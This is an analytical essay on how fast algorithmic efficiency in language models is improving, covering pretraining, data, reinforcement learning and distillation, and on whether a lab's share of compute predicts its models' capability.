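Most later work starts from a 2024 paper by Anson Ho and colleagues, which Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress in language models* summarises. They estimate that the compute needed for a given capability fell by a factor of about three each year. They used 231 language models, measured capability by how well each predicted text, and considered only pretraining. Their data run from 2012 to 2023, so the estimate covers the period before reasoning models.

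Ho and colleagues' December 2025 paper on combining benchmarks measures capability with its own index instead of text prediction, so its estimates include some of the gains from post-training. By its main method, the compute needed for a given capability falls about 6× a year. Following record-holding models gives 10× and an ordinary regression on the index gives 20×, so the choice of method alone changes the estimate by a factor of about three.

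The highest figures are in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), written by Aaron Scher for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on risks from advanced AI. For many capability levels, Scher drew a line through the models from 2023 to 2025 that set records for reaching that level with the least compute. He used Epoch AI's compute estimates and measured capability with the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. On the median line, the compute needed falls 16-fold a year, halving about every three months. Scher's average across levels, which uses subjective weights, is about 60-fold a year.

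| Estimate | What it covers | Rate per year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues' 2024 paper | Pretraining, 2012–2023 | 3× | 1.5–64× |
| Whitfill and colleagues | Mostly pretraining | 3× | 2–40× |
| Ho and colleagues, main method | Mostly pretraining | 6× | 2–50× |
| Ho and colleagues, record-holders | Mostly pretraining | 10× | 2–400× |
| Ho and colleagues, regression | Mostly pretraining | 20× | 7–40× |
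| MIRI, median line | Catch-up, with post-training | 16× | |
| MIRI, weighted average | Catch-up, with post-training | 60× | |
| MIRI, Scher's guess for the next year | Catch-up | 20× | 2–200× |
| Epoch AI, the essay author's guess | All training | 10× | 2–50× |

One objection to the 60× figure is that it depends on models that used compute inefficiently, such as xAI's Grok 3 and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. If the first model to reach a given score wasted compute, an ordinary model that reaches it later will look like a large advance in efficiency. Scher replies, in the discussion of *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, that the trends are also steep at capability levels that don't include these models. At index scores of 30, 35 and 40, the rates are about 17×, 26× and 17× per year. This is a good defence of the median figure, but all three rates are less than half of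 60×.

The same discussion raises other reasons to think the rates are too high. Developers may have tuned later models to the benchmarks, test questions may have leaked into their training data, and more of the later models were trained to reason.

The objection about wasteful models also applies to record-holder lines in general. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed about as well, with about a fifth of the compute by the estimates used in Epoch AI's essay. If compute fell fivefold every month, it would fall by a factor of about 244 million (5^12) in a year, and nobody believes that efficiency grew that fast. The calculation treats a difference between two labs at one date as progress over time. Any of the estimates could contain a smaller version of this mistake, because few of them separate what the field learned from what one lab already knew.

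The studies also measure different things. Catch-up progress is the fall in the compute needed to reach a capability that some model already has. A follower can train a small model on a stronger model's outputs, and analysts usually count only the small model's compute. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of a larger model's performance with 3% of that model's training compute. Such methods help followers catch up but don't necessarily advance the frontier. A study of pretraining would also miss gains from post-training, such as the gain of about 10× that early reasoning models brought on some science and mathematics benchmarks.

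A more direct comparison gives an estimate near the bottom of the range. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, an open model from 2025, took about as much compute to train as GPT-3 did in 2020 but does much better on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. The improvement is equivalent to a 2× to 5× gain in compute efficiency each year.

The price of using a model with a given level of performance has also fallen, by 13-fold a year since 2023 according to *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026). But this price can fall because of changes in chips or profit margins, even if training has not become more efficient.

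There is good evidence that efficiency is rising several-fold a year, but poor evidence for any more exact figure. The higher estimates are more relevant to how long only the leader has a capability, and the lower ones to how fast better methods advance the frontier.

### Gains that grow with scale

Epoch AI's essay points out that efficiency gains of 10× a year would make DeepSeek-V3 about a million times as efficient as GPT-2, which OpenAI released almost six years earlier. The two models have fairly similar designs, so a gain that large is hard to explain.

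In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) retrained older designs to find the source of that progress. They compared the Transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, with the LSTM, the leading design before 2017. They also replaced parts of a small modern Transformer with older ones and measured how much more compute it needed to reach the same loss. Most of the parts they tested had reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. The individual savings since the LSTM multiply to 21.7×, but a model with all the improvements was only 7.9× as efficient as an LSTM because the improvements overlap.

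These were tiny models, and the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew when Gundlach and colleagues trained larger ones. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a fairly easy loss target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. The gains from later refinements to the Transformer did not grow with model size.

An advantage that grows in this way means the two designs improve with compute at different rates. Suppose the part of the loss that training can remove falls as C^(−a) for the old design and as C^(−b) for the new one, with b larger than a. To match an old model trained with compute C, the new design then needs compute proportional to C^(a/b). The saving is therefore proportional to C^(1 − a/b), which grows with C. In figures that Epoch AI quotes from the study, the saving was 6.3× at 10^15 FLOP and 26× at 3 × 10^16 FLOP. Between those two points,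 the saving grew about 2.6-fold for each tenfold increase in compute.

Gundlach and colleagues found that the benefits of one other change, the adoption of the "Chinchilla" rule, also vary with scale. Developers used to put most of any extra compute into more parameters, but in 2022 the Chinchilla study showed that they should increase parameters and training data in equal proportion. When Gundlach and colleagues extended their results to 2023 compute levels, they accounted for a total gain of 3,360× over the LSTM. The switch to the Transformer contributed 352× and the Chinchilla rule 3.7×, which together make up 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale.

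On this account, a large part of measured algorithmic progress came from applying ever more compute to two good ideas. A developer that adopted both without increasing its compute would have gained much less. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that algorithmic progress has benefited developers with large amounts of compute more than smaller ones. In the logarithmic rule, a scale-dependent algorithm raises k. If a new method that every lab used raised k from 4 to 6.5, the lead from a tenfold advantage in compute would grow from 9 points to 15.

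However, the experiments were much smaller than frontier training runs. The largest Transformer had 29 million parameters, and according to Epoch AI's essay, the study extrapolates its curves by about five orders of magnitude to reach 10^23 FLOP. Large training runs in 2026 use about a thousand times more compute than that. The study also leaves out post-training and gains from better data. Both ideas it identifies have been public for years, so they can't explain differences between today's labs. Newer methods may also depend on scale. Epoch AI's essay cites a 2025 study by Khatri and colleagues in which improved reinforcement learning algorithms changed the slope of the training curves.

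### Better data or better models

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, tested the effect of data directly. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took a published recipe for building and training a model and a public collection of training text. They trained models with combinations of recipes and text from different years, using up to 10^19 FLOP. Because loss is not comparable between models trained on different text, they scored the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks.

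At 10^19 FLOP, the newer data made training 12.0 times as efficient and the newer recipes made it 3.7 times as efficient. The two effects were mostly independent, so together they would have made training about 44 times as efficient over six years, or 1.9× a year. This rate is below every central estimate in the table, as expected if better methods bring only small gains in small models. The recipes' modest contribution also fits Gundlach and colleagues' findings, since the Transformer was already standard in 2019.

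The data became larger and better. The 2019 dataset held about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. Later datasets draw on scrapes of the whole internet and filter them much better, sometimes using models trained to predict which text will improve performance.

Patel and Han give several reasons why the split between data and recipes may be different at the frontier, where training runs are about ten million times larger. A small model has little room to store what it learns, so poor text hurts it a lot, while a large model has more room and may do better with a bigger, messier collection. Strict filtering can even do harm, because it leaves so little text that the developer must train on it dozens of times. This problem is worse for frontier labs, which train on up to 100 times more data than is ideal for the model's size because smaller models are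 cheaper to run.

The experiment also understates the value of better model design. Many design advances solved problems that appear only in large runs, such as unstable training or chips running out of memory. These advances save little compute in a small model, but without them a developer couldn't do a 10^26 FLOP run. They are therefore worth most to the actors with the most compute.

Patel and Han did not test synthetic data, which is text that models write to train other models. They also used only public data, which any developer can download. According to Epoch AI's essay, OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars on data, including tasks for reinforcement learning. If data drive most progress at the frontier too, a lab could get ahead by spending more on data, which a cap on chips would not prevent.

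### How little compute Anthropic uses

In December 2026, Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 FLOP to train. That figure includes reinforcement learning, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a thread on the forum LessWrong. Kaplan also wrote that algorithmic progress has been the main source of capability growth in recent years, and that public estimates of Anthropic's training compute have typically been too high.

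A run of 10^26 FLOP is small next to the large labs' compute. Anthropic used about 1.2 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. At 40% of peak speed, that fleet could finish such a run in two and a half days. An actor with 100,000 H100s could do it in a month. The final training run is therefore too small to be what keeps most actors from building a model of this kind. They would also need Anthropic's methods, and finding those takes compute. Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

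The disclosure doesn't state how much compute Anthropic's largest models took. In a reply to backslashN, the forum user Vladimir Nesov points out that the statement covers most of the models, so there may be exceptions. He thinks Anthropic may have used more than 10^26 FLOP for Mythos and Fable, its most capable lines, and probably for Opus 5.5 as well. As an illustration, he supposes that the first version of Fable 5 took 3 × 10^26 FLOP and that methods found since are three times as efficient, so Anthropic could now build a model of the same level with 10^26 FLOP. He guesses that its next, larger model will take about 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP. These numbers are speculative, but if they are roughly right, Anthropic's biggest runs are still growing while the compute needed to match its earlier models falls.

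Nesov previously guessed that some of the Opus 4 models took 3 × 10^26 FLOP, at least three times what he now thinks likely. If analysts overestimate the compute of the newest models, they underestimate those models' efficiency and therefore the rate of algorithmic progress. A threefold overestimate at the end of a three-year series lowers the estimated annual rate of progress by a factor of about 1.4.

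Kaplan's statement seems to contradict Mertens and colleagues' finding that compute accounts for 80–90% of performance at the frontier. But that finding excludes reasoning models and relies on the kind of public compute estimates that Kaplan says were too high for Anthropic. Anthropic knows its own figures, so its account is better evidence about Anthropic, though it may not apply to other labs.

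### OpenAI's and Anthropic's loss curves

Two weeks before Anthropic's disclosure, OpenAI published the pretraining loss of its models since GPT-3.5. The loss measures how well each model predicts code from OpenAI's codebase that it didn't see in training. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) proposes that labs use this measure to set shared safety standards. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, acknowledges that the figures give competitors a clearer picture of where the company stands.

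In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, written for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to the data. Pretraining loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026. From February 2026, it fell by about 0.156 a year, about seven times as fast. At those rates, OpenAI made more progress on pretraining between February and November 2026 than in the previous three years.

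The flat stretch before the break is also surprising. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. If pretraining efficiency grew 3× a year, it should have risen at least 20-fold in that time. OpenAI may have used the efficiency gains to make models smaller and cheaper to run, which would have kept loss level while compute fell. In that case, nearly all the gain in capability would have come from post-training and reasoning. GPT-4o and o3 had roughly equal losses but capability scores of 127 and 149, according to *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026).

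Loss also falls when a developer uses more compute, so the acceleration since February isn't necessarily a jump in algorithmic efficiency. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), another LessWrong thread, offers an explanation that requires no sudden speed-up in research. On this account, OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, fixed the problem in about March 2026, and applied two years of accumulated research all at once. It then moved quickly to larger runs because it already had the chips. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had described that spring's model as two years of research coming to fruition. Outsiders can't decide between this account and a real acceleration without knowing how much compute went into each model, which OpenAI hasn't published.

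Some of the change may also come from how OpenAI measures loss. Mowshowitz mentions a worry that the figures don't correct for a change in how OpenAI's models divide text into tokens, and OpenAI says its test set is small. The researcher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artefact, partly because newer models train on more code. Ivanov's study of open models, *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, weakens the objection about code, because it measured loss on code, web text and other material and got much the same results with each.

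Kaplan published a similar curve for Anthropic, which goes back to the first Claude model in 2023 and also slopes downwards. The two curves can't show which company has better methods, because neither company has given the compute behind each point, and differences in test data and in how the models divide text make the levels hard to compare.

### Shared gains and private gains

Efficiency affects the lead between two actors only through the ratio of their efficiencies, A₁/A₂, so we can't tell from these rates alone whether compute share predicts capability. If a published discovery makes both actors ten times as efficient, the ratio stays the same. With k at 6.5, each gains 15 points and the lead doesn't change. Compute could therefore predict rank perfectly even if efficiency improved extremely fast, as long as all actors shared the improvement.

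An efficiency improvement that only one actor has works like extra compute. If a lab discovers how to train three times as efficiently and keeps the method secret, it gains 7 points on its rivals, as much as it would from tripling its training compute.

The overall rate of progress determines how much a head start is worth. If efficiency across the field grows by a factor of r each year, a lab whose methods are m months ahead has a private efficiency multiplier of r^(m/12).

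| Yearly rate | 3 months ahead | 6 months ahead | 12 months ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3× | 1.3 | 1.7 | 3 |
| 6× | 1.6 | 2.4 | 6 |
| 10× | 1.8 | 3.2 | 10 |
| 20× | 2.1 | 4.5 | 20 |

At the end of 2025, OpenAI used 1.5 times as much compute as Anthropic and 2.8 times as much as SpaceXAI. If their training runs differed by the same ratios, and the compute needed for a given capability falls sixfold a year, Anthropic could have made up the difference with methods three months ahead of OpenAI's. SpaceXAI would have needed to be about seven months ahead. At the same rate, the apparent 12-fold difference in efficiency between GPT-5 and Grok 4 would amount to about 17 months of progress. That seems a lot for two labs that could read the same papers and hire from the same pool of researchers, so the compute estimates may be wrong.

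The figures in the table are for a lab that shares none of its advances and whose rivals learn nothing from it. A head start is worth less than the table implies if the leader keeps only some of its advances to itself, and it lasts only until rivals find or copy the methods.

There is some evidence that labs hold private efficiency gains. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said the company believes it trains more efficiently than its peers, though he admitted that it can't see their data (IT之家, *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs*, 2026). He was supporting a compute threshold of 10^25 FLOP instead of 10^26 for regulating models, a change he expected to affect Anthropic more than most other developers.

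Anthropic also acts as though its methods would help its rivals. It gave METR access to internal evidence for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), then redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

Some of the gains are in unreleased models. Anthropic's charts include three, from August, September and November 2026, according to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (机器之心, 2026). The November model scores well above Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's best released model at the time. A ranking based on released models would miss that lead, whether it came from better methods or more compute.

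## Do reinforcement learning and longer reasoning weaken the link?

Mertens and colleagues left reasoning models out of their main regression, but these models have since come to dominate the frontier. A reasoning model writes out many intermediate steps before it answers. Developers train models to do this with reinforcement learning, which at first needed very little compute compared with pretraining. For a year or two, labs could raise capability a lot without larger pretraining runs, so the size of those runs predicted less well which models were best.

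### How reinforcement learning produces long reasoning

A pretrained model can produce some reasoning because its training text includes worked solutions, but it does so unreliably. Reinforcement learning makes the model use successful kinds of reasoning more often. For this, the developer needs many problems whose answers a computer can check, such as maths problems with known answers or programming tasks with automatic tests.

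Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, describe a typical version. The model receives 48 maths problems at a time and writes 16 solutions to each. Each solution has up to about 12,000 tokens of reasoning, followed by up to about 2,000 tokens of final answer. A program scores the answers, and the training process compares each attempt with the others at the same problem:

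advantage = reward − average reward of the 16 attempts

Suppose a correct answer earns 1, a wrong answer earns 0, and four of the 16 attempts are correct. The average is 0.25, so each correct attempt has an advantage of +0.75 and each wrong one −0.25. The training process then adjusts the model's parameters to make the tokens in the correct attempts more likely and those in the wrong attempts less likely. The longest runs repeated this adjustment more than 7,000 times. If attempts that include checking or a second approach are correct more often, the model learns to do these things more often without having to be shown how. Solutions also tend to get longer, and Khatri and colleagues had to cut off the longest ones to keep training stable.

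If all 16 attempts fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem, so the method needs a pretrained model that already succeeds sometimes. This fits Pachocki's view that other training methods mostly harness intelligence that comes from pretraining.

Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, tested whether reinforcement learning adds new reasoning or only makes models use their existing reasoning more often. They trained two open models, Alibaba's Qwen3-14B and Google's Gemma-3-12B, on 48,000 maths problems. They sorted Qwen's solutions to 240 questions by strategy, with 16 attempts per question from before training and 16 from after. The average number of strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. But 12.7% of the later solutions used a strategy absent from all 16 earlier attempts at the same question. Some of those strategies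 may have been new, or the original model might have used them if given a few more attempts.

Both models got better at maths, but their results in other subjects rose or fell depending on the model and the training data. At least in models of this size, the gains from reinforcement learning seem narrower than those from pretraining.

### How longer reasoning buys accuracy

At two operations per parameter per token, a model with 100 billion parameters uses about 4 × 10^14 FLOP to write a 2,000-token answer. Writing 12,000 tokens of reasoning first raises that to 2.8 × 10^15, or seven times as much. The extra tokens help because the model can do only a limited amount of computation per token, and writing down intermediate results lets it use them in later steps.

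Another way to use inference-time compute is to make more attempts. If a model has probability p of solving a problem in one attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in N attempts is:

1 − (1 − p)^N

If each independent attempt has a 5% chance of being correct, the chance that at least one is correct rises to 51% with 14 attempts and 99% with 90. The user benefits only if they can recognise the correct attempt.

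In practice the gains level off much sooner, because a model has almost no chance on some problems. On the BoxNet task, the original Qwen model solved 3.8% of problems in one attempt and 34% in 1,024 attempts. With a 3.8% chance on every problem, it would have solved nearly all of them within 200 attempts. After reinforcement learning, it solved 9.9% in one attempt and 51% in 1,024, so a thousandfold increase in inference-time compute still left about half the problems unsolved.

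On BoxNet, reinforcement learning raised Qwen's success rate with both one attempt and 1,024 attempts. Cheng and colleagues more often found, especially in maths, that it raised the success rate with one attempt but lowered it with 1,024.

An essay that Epoch AI published with a Google DeepMind policy newsletter compares OpenAI's GPT-4o with o1, an early reasoning model that OpenAI probably built on GPT-4o, to show how large the combined effect of reinforcement learning and longer reasoning can be. Scores rose from 48% to 77% on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, and from 50% to 95% on the hardest level of the MATH benchmark. The essay estimates that o1's reasoning training took less than 10% as much compute as GPT-4o's pretraining, and argues that using the same compute for more pretraining would have made almost no difference.

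The comparison overstates the effect of training alone, because o1 ran at its highest reasoning setting and so used much more inference-time compute than GPT-4o. Both tests also have easily checked answers, which suits this kind of training.

### Equal loss and unequal scores

The loss figures that OpenAI and Anthropic published in late 2026 make it possible to compare pretraining with final capability. The table uses the losses and scores that Kaplan discusses, as 机器之心 reports them. The scores come from Anthropic's internal version of the ECI, so the last column adds Epoch AI's scores as a check. Losses are comparable only between models from the same company.

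| Model | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's index | Epoch AI's index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) | 0.279 | 130 | 130.0 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet (October 2024) | 0.279 | 132.9 | 134.1 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) | 0.279 | 140.5 | 141.6 |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 0.904 | 127 | 128.3 |
| o1 (December 2024) | 0.904 | 142.5 | 142.3 |
| GPT-4.5 (February 2025) | 0.876 | 137 | 137.2 |
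| o3 (April 2025) | 0.902 | 149 | 146.8 |

From GPT-4o to o3, the score rose by about 20 points while loss barely changed. GPT-4.5 had the lowest loss of the four OpenAI models but scored about 10 points below o3. These gaps are too large to be noise. Epoch AI's 90% interval is 131.4 to 139.3 for GPT-4.5 and 143.9 to 148.9 for o3. Among the Claude models, the difference in score between 3.5 and 3.6 is within the margin of error, but the difference between 3.5 and 3.7 is not. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, reports Kaplan's conclusion that loss sets a rough lower bound on a model's capability but no upper bound.

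Under the logarithmic rule, the 14-point gap between GPT-4o and o1 on Epoch AI's index equals the gain expected from a ninefold increase in training compute if k is 6.5, or a 33-fold increase if k is 4. Some of that gain came from inference-time compute. So did some of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's gain, since the model could use up to 64,000 tokens of reasoning in the setting Epoch AI scored.

Two models with equal loss may have used different amounts of compute, because better methods can lower the compute needed for a given loss. GPT-4.5 is a more direct test. OpenAI pretrained it with ten times as much compute as GPT-4, and it performed at least as well as the pretraining trend predicted, according to tmychow in *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting*. In Epoch AI's scores, GPT-4.5 is 11 points above the original GPT-4, which is within the 9 to 15 points that the logarithmic rule predicts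 for a tenfold increase in compute.

GPT-4.5 was disappointing because rivals had found cheaper ways to improve their models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released three days before GPT-4.5, scored about four points higher. In a note quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, Anthropic told the writer Ethan Mollick that Claude 3.7 Sonnet took less than 10^26 FLOP and a few tens of millions of dollars to train. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4.5 cost hundreds of millions. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, told Transformer in *Where have the really big AI models gone?* that he believes OpenAI considered GPT-4.5 worse at coding than even Claude 3.6 Sonnet.

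In 2026, however, loss ranked Anthropic's models well. Kaplan's charts give both numbers for seven of that year's models:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's index |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Fable 5.1 | 0.248 | 174.6 |
| Opus 5.5 | 0.243 | 177.4 |
| Internal model, August | 0.238 | 175.8 |
| Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Internal model, September | 0.231 | 181.8 |
| Internal model, November | 0.225 | 186.3 |

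Only Opus 5.5 and the August model are out of order, which gives a rank correlation of 0.96 between low loss and high scores. Perhaps all seven had extensive reinforcement learning, so the differences in pretraining showed up again. But both measures improved over time, so they would have moved together even if neither affected the other.

The points gained for a given fall in loss also vary a lot. Fable 5.1 scored 4.7 points more than Fable 5 with a loss only 0.002 lower, while Fable 5.2 scored 2 points more than Opus 5.5 with a loss 0.006 lower. OpenAI's loss has fallen about seven times as fast since February 2026 as before, according to Cotra and Denain, but its index scores have not risen correspondingly faster.

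### Why GPT-5 took less compute than GPT-4.5

GPT-5 was better than GPT-4.5 and very likely took less compute to train. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) starts its explanation with the fact that, until about September 2024, labs typically used 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training.

Suppose a lab spends $200 million on pretraining a model and $2 million on post-training it. Tripling the pretraining would cost another $400 million, while tripling the post-training would cost another $4 million. Epoch AI argues that, with the new reasoning methods, tripling the post-training would improve the model at least as much. It estimates that these methods let a developer cut pretraining compute about tenfold without losing performance, which would reduce the lab's total cost from $202 million to $22 million. Epoch AI describes the tenfold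 figure as rough, because the data are limited and the saving depends on the benchmark.

OpenAI could in principle have given GPT-4.5 the same training, but Epoch AI thinks OpenAI lacked the time, experimental compute and data. Reinforcement learning requires running the model repeatedly, which is slower and more expensive with a large model, and developers have to test new methods at each size. OpenAI was also under pressure to release something soon, partly because Anthropic's models were better at coding, so it post-trained a smaller model as far as it could. Epoch AI reconstructed this from outside the company, but its account fits the scores and the release dates.

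Other labs also reached the state of the art without the largest training runs. Epoch AI found that most state-of-the-art models in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times GPT-4's training compute. Over the same period, the compute used for the largest runs grew fivefold a year, or about 56-fold in total. Some of the largest models, such as Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth, did not clearly beat smaller competing models.

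The gains took little compute only because post-training was a tiny part of the total. If post-training compute starts at 1% of pretraining compute and grows tenfold every four months, the two are equal after eight months. At that point, tripling post-training takes as much additional compute as tripling pretraining. In September 2025, Epoch AI expected growth at this pace to last little more than a year and predicted that GPT-6 would take more training compute than GPT-4.5. The steep fall in OpenAI's pretraining loss since February 2026 is consistent with that prediction.

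### How capability grows with reinforcement learning compute

Reinforcement learning has its own relationship between compute and performance. Khatri and colleagues spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours measuring it and found that an S-shaped curve fits well:

pass rate = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

C is the compute used for reinforcement learning, R₀ is the initial pass rate, and A is the ceiling that the pass rate approaches. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its possible gain, and B controls how steep the curve is. Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first half of a 100,000 GPU-hour run and correctly predicted the second half.

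The paper's best recipe had a pass-rate ceiling of 61%. With a starting pass rate of 30% and B set to 1 for illustration, the model reaches about 46% at C_mid, 58% with ten times as much compute, and just under 61% with a hundred times as much. An actor far along the curve therefore gains little from having ten times its rival's compute.

A better recipe can raise the ceiling itself. When Khatri and colleagues used higher numerical precision in the model's final layer, the ceiling rose from 52% to 61%. If the curve holds, no amount of extra compute would have taken the less precise version past 52%. Some methods that did better in small runs had lower ceilings, so a lab needs enough compute for fairly long runs to learn which method is best. Larger pretrained models had higher ceilings too, which is another reason to think pretraining still matters.

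The ceiling applies to one model and one set of about 53,000 maths problems, which the model saw repeatedly. A lab that adds harder problems or starts from a better pretrained model gets a new curve, so a plateau in one run doesn't mean reinforcement learning in general has stopped working. The longest run used hundreds of times less compute than 10^26 FLOP. Cheng and colleagues later showed mathematically why curves of this shape could arise, but when they used early training results to predict later ones, the accuracy varied with the training data and the subject tested.

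OpenAI used more than ten times as much reinforcement learning compute for o3 as for o1, and o3 scored 4.5 points higher on Epoch AI's index and 6.5 points higher on Anthropic's. These gains are smaller than the logarithmic rule predicts for a tenfold increase in a model's total training compute, but the increase also took much less compute, since reinforcement learning was still a small part of the total. This is weak evidence about the rate of return on reinforcement learning compute, because it comes from only one pair of models, which probably differed in other ways too.

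The compute used for reasoning training has been growing about tenfold every three to five months, compared with four- to fivefold a year for pretraining, according to the essay by Epoch AI and its co-authors. Reasoning training's share of training compute is hard to measure from outside, even for a well-documented model such as DeepSeek's R1-Zero. Reinforcement learning alone raised that model's score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, from 10% to 71%. Epoch AI puts the compute for this at 20% of the model's pretraining compute, and Khatri and colleagues put it at 3.75%.

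### Which measure of compute still predicts capability

There is good evidence that the size of a pretraining run predicted capability less well in 2024 and 2025 than it had before. Two labs' own loss figures and Epoch AI's separate scores point that way, as does GPT-4.5, for which the increase in compute is known. But the evidence covers only a handful of models, and the 2026 figures suggest that pretraining may be regaining some of its predictive power.

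Adding reinforcement learning compute to the total gives a more complete measure, but the total still counts every FLOP as equally useful. During this period, a FLOP of reasoning training often improved capability far more than a FLOP of pretraining. Even with reinforcement learning included, the total would have ranked GPT-4.5 above GPT-5.

R&D compute may be a better predictor because it also includes the experiments behind new methods. OpenAI's spending on R&D compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025, even though the final training run for GPT-5 was smaller than the one for GPT-4.5. The near tie between OpenAI and Anthropic in July 2026 also fits their similar R&D compute. But these are only two observations, both based on rough estimates, and labs disclose too little to repeat the 809-model regression with R&D compute.

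The timing of new methods can also outweigh R&D compute for a while. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread that began in 2024, nostalgebraist points out that OpenAI's progress on the ECI roughly doubled in speed in 2024, while Anthropic's only did in late 2025. He suspects that both accelerations came from large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning, which Anthropic adopted later. Others attribute Anthropic's acceleration to AI coding agents. If nostalgebraist is right, OpenAI's lead between the two accelerations owed a lot to starting earlier.

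The effect of a cap depends on which of these quantities it limits. According to 机器之心, Kaplan thinks a developer might stay at the frontier without ever using more than 10^26 FLOP in one training run, even if it didn't limit the pace of its own research. He also expects labs facing a limit on pretraining to apply more reinforcement learning to smaller models. A cap on all the chips a lab uses would be harder to avoid this way, because pretraining, reinforcement learning, experiments and long reasoning would all have to share them.

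## How do actors with far less compute stay close to the frontier?

US export controls limit the chips that Chinese developers can buy. In 2025, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as the Chinese labs MiniMax and Zhipu AI (now usually called Z.ai) combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). Yet the best Chinese models are only months behind the frontier. Many of them are also open-weight, meaning that the developer publishes the parameters for anyone to download, run and modify.

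Actors with far less compute may stay close to the frontier by using what the leaders' compute produced. If so, the leaders' compute still determines how fast everyone advances, even though the small gap between leaders and followers appears to be evidence that compute share predicts little.

Epoch AI considers whether each way of keeping up with the frontier helps compute-poor labs more than compute-rich ones, because gains that both share leave the gap unchanged.

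### Copying methods and building on open models

Published research mostly doesn't explain how actors with less compute keep up, because every lab can read it. DeepSeek developed GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, and labs with far more compute can use it too. Researchers who change jobs also carry methods in both directions, from OpenAI to smaller companies such as Mistral and from universities to the big labs.

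Leaders keep many of their methods secret, but rivals still learn from a product launch that something is possible. Epoch AI calls this a "four minute mile" effect, after the running time many people thought impossible until Roger Bannister achieved it. Suppose a lab has ten ideas for making models reason and only one works. Finding it by testing them in random order takes 5.5 tests on average. A rival with good hints about the answer may need only one or two, and it can assign more people to the work because it knows they will succeed.

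A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's model of protein structure, within seven months of its release. Several labs built reasoning models within months of OpenAI's o1. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek trained one of them, R1, with 4 × 10^24 FLOP, compared with a speculative 4 × 10^25 for o1.

Even if a lab understood a new method on the day of its release, it would need perhaps three months to train a model with it, and the leaders would make further progress in that time. MiniMax and Zhipu also spend more on experiments than on final training runs, so copying has not eliminated their research costs.

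A developer can skip pretraining by starting from an open-weight model. Moonshot AI, another Chinese lab, used about 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP to train Kimi K2.5, according to Epoch AI's data. A firm with 500 H100s running at 40% of peak speed would need 11 months to do the same computation, but it can download the finished model instead. An actor with enough chips to run the best open-weight model is therefore no further behind the frontier than that model is. Compute-rich countries also benefit. Hsiao (2026), in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models*, describes prominent US developers building products on Chinese open models.

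### How distillation works

Distillation favours followers more clearly, because the leader has no stronger model to learn from. The follower collects questions in the areas it wants to improve and sends them to the stronger model, the teacher. It stores the answers, along with any reasoning it can see, and discards the bad ones, for instance by running the code or checking the arithmetic. It then trains its own model, the student, to predict the remaining answers token by token. For an answer of T tokens, training reduces this quantity:

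loss = −(1/T) × Σ ln p(token | question and earlier tokens)

Here p is the probability that the student gives to the token the teacher wrote. A token the student gave a 10% chance adds 2.3 to the sum, and one it gave a 50% chance adds 0.7. In the strict sense, distillation means learning from the probabilities that the teacher gives to every possible next token. Outside customers usually see only the text, so followers have to use this looser version.

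Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, job advertisements and other documents for *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (AsiaOne, 2026). In one 2024 project, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from o1, translated them with another OpenAI model and used the resulting 10,750 examples to further train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that this approach appeals to developers short of compute because they can reuse the result of one expensive query.

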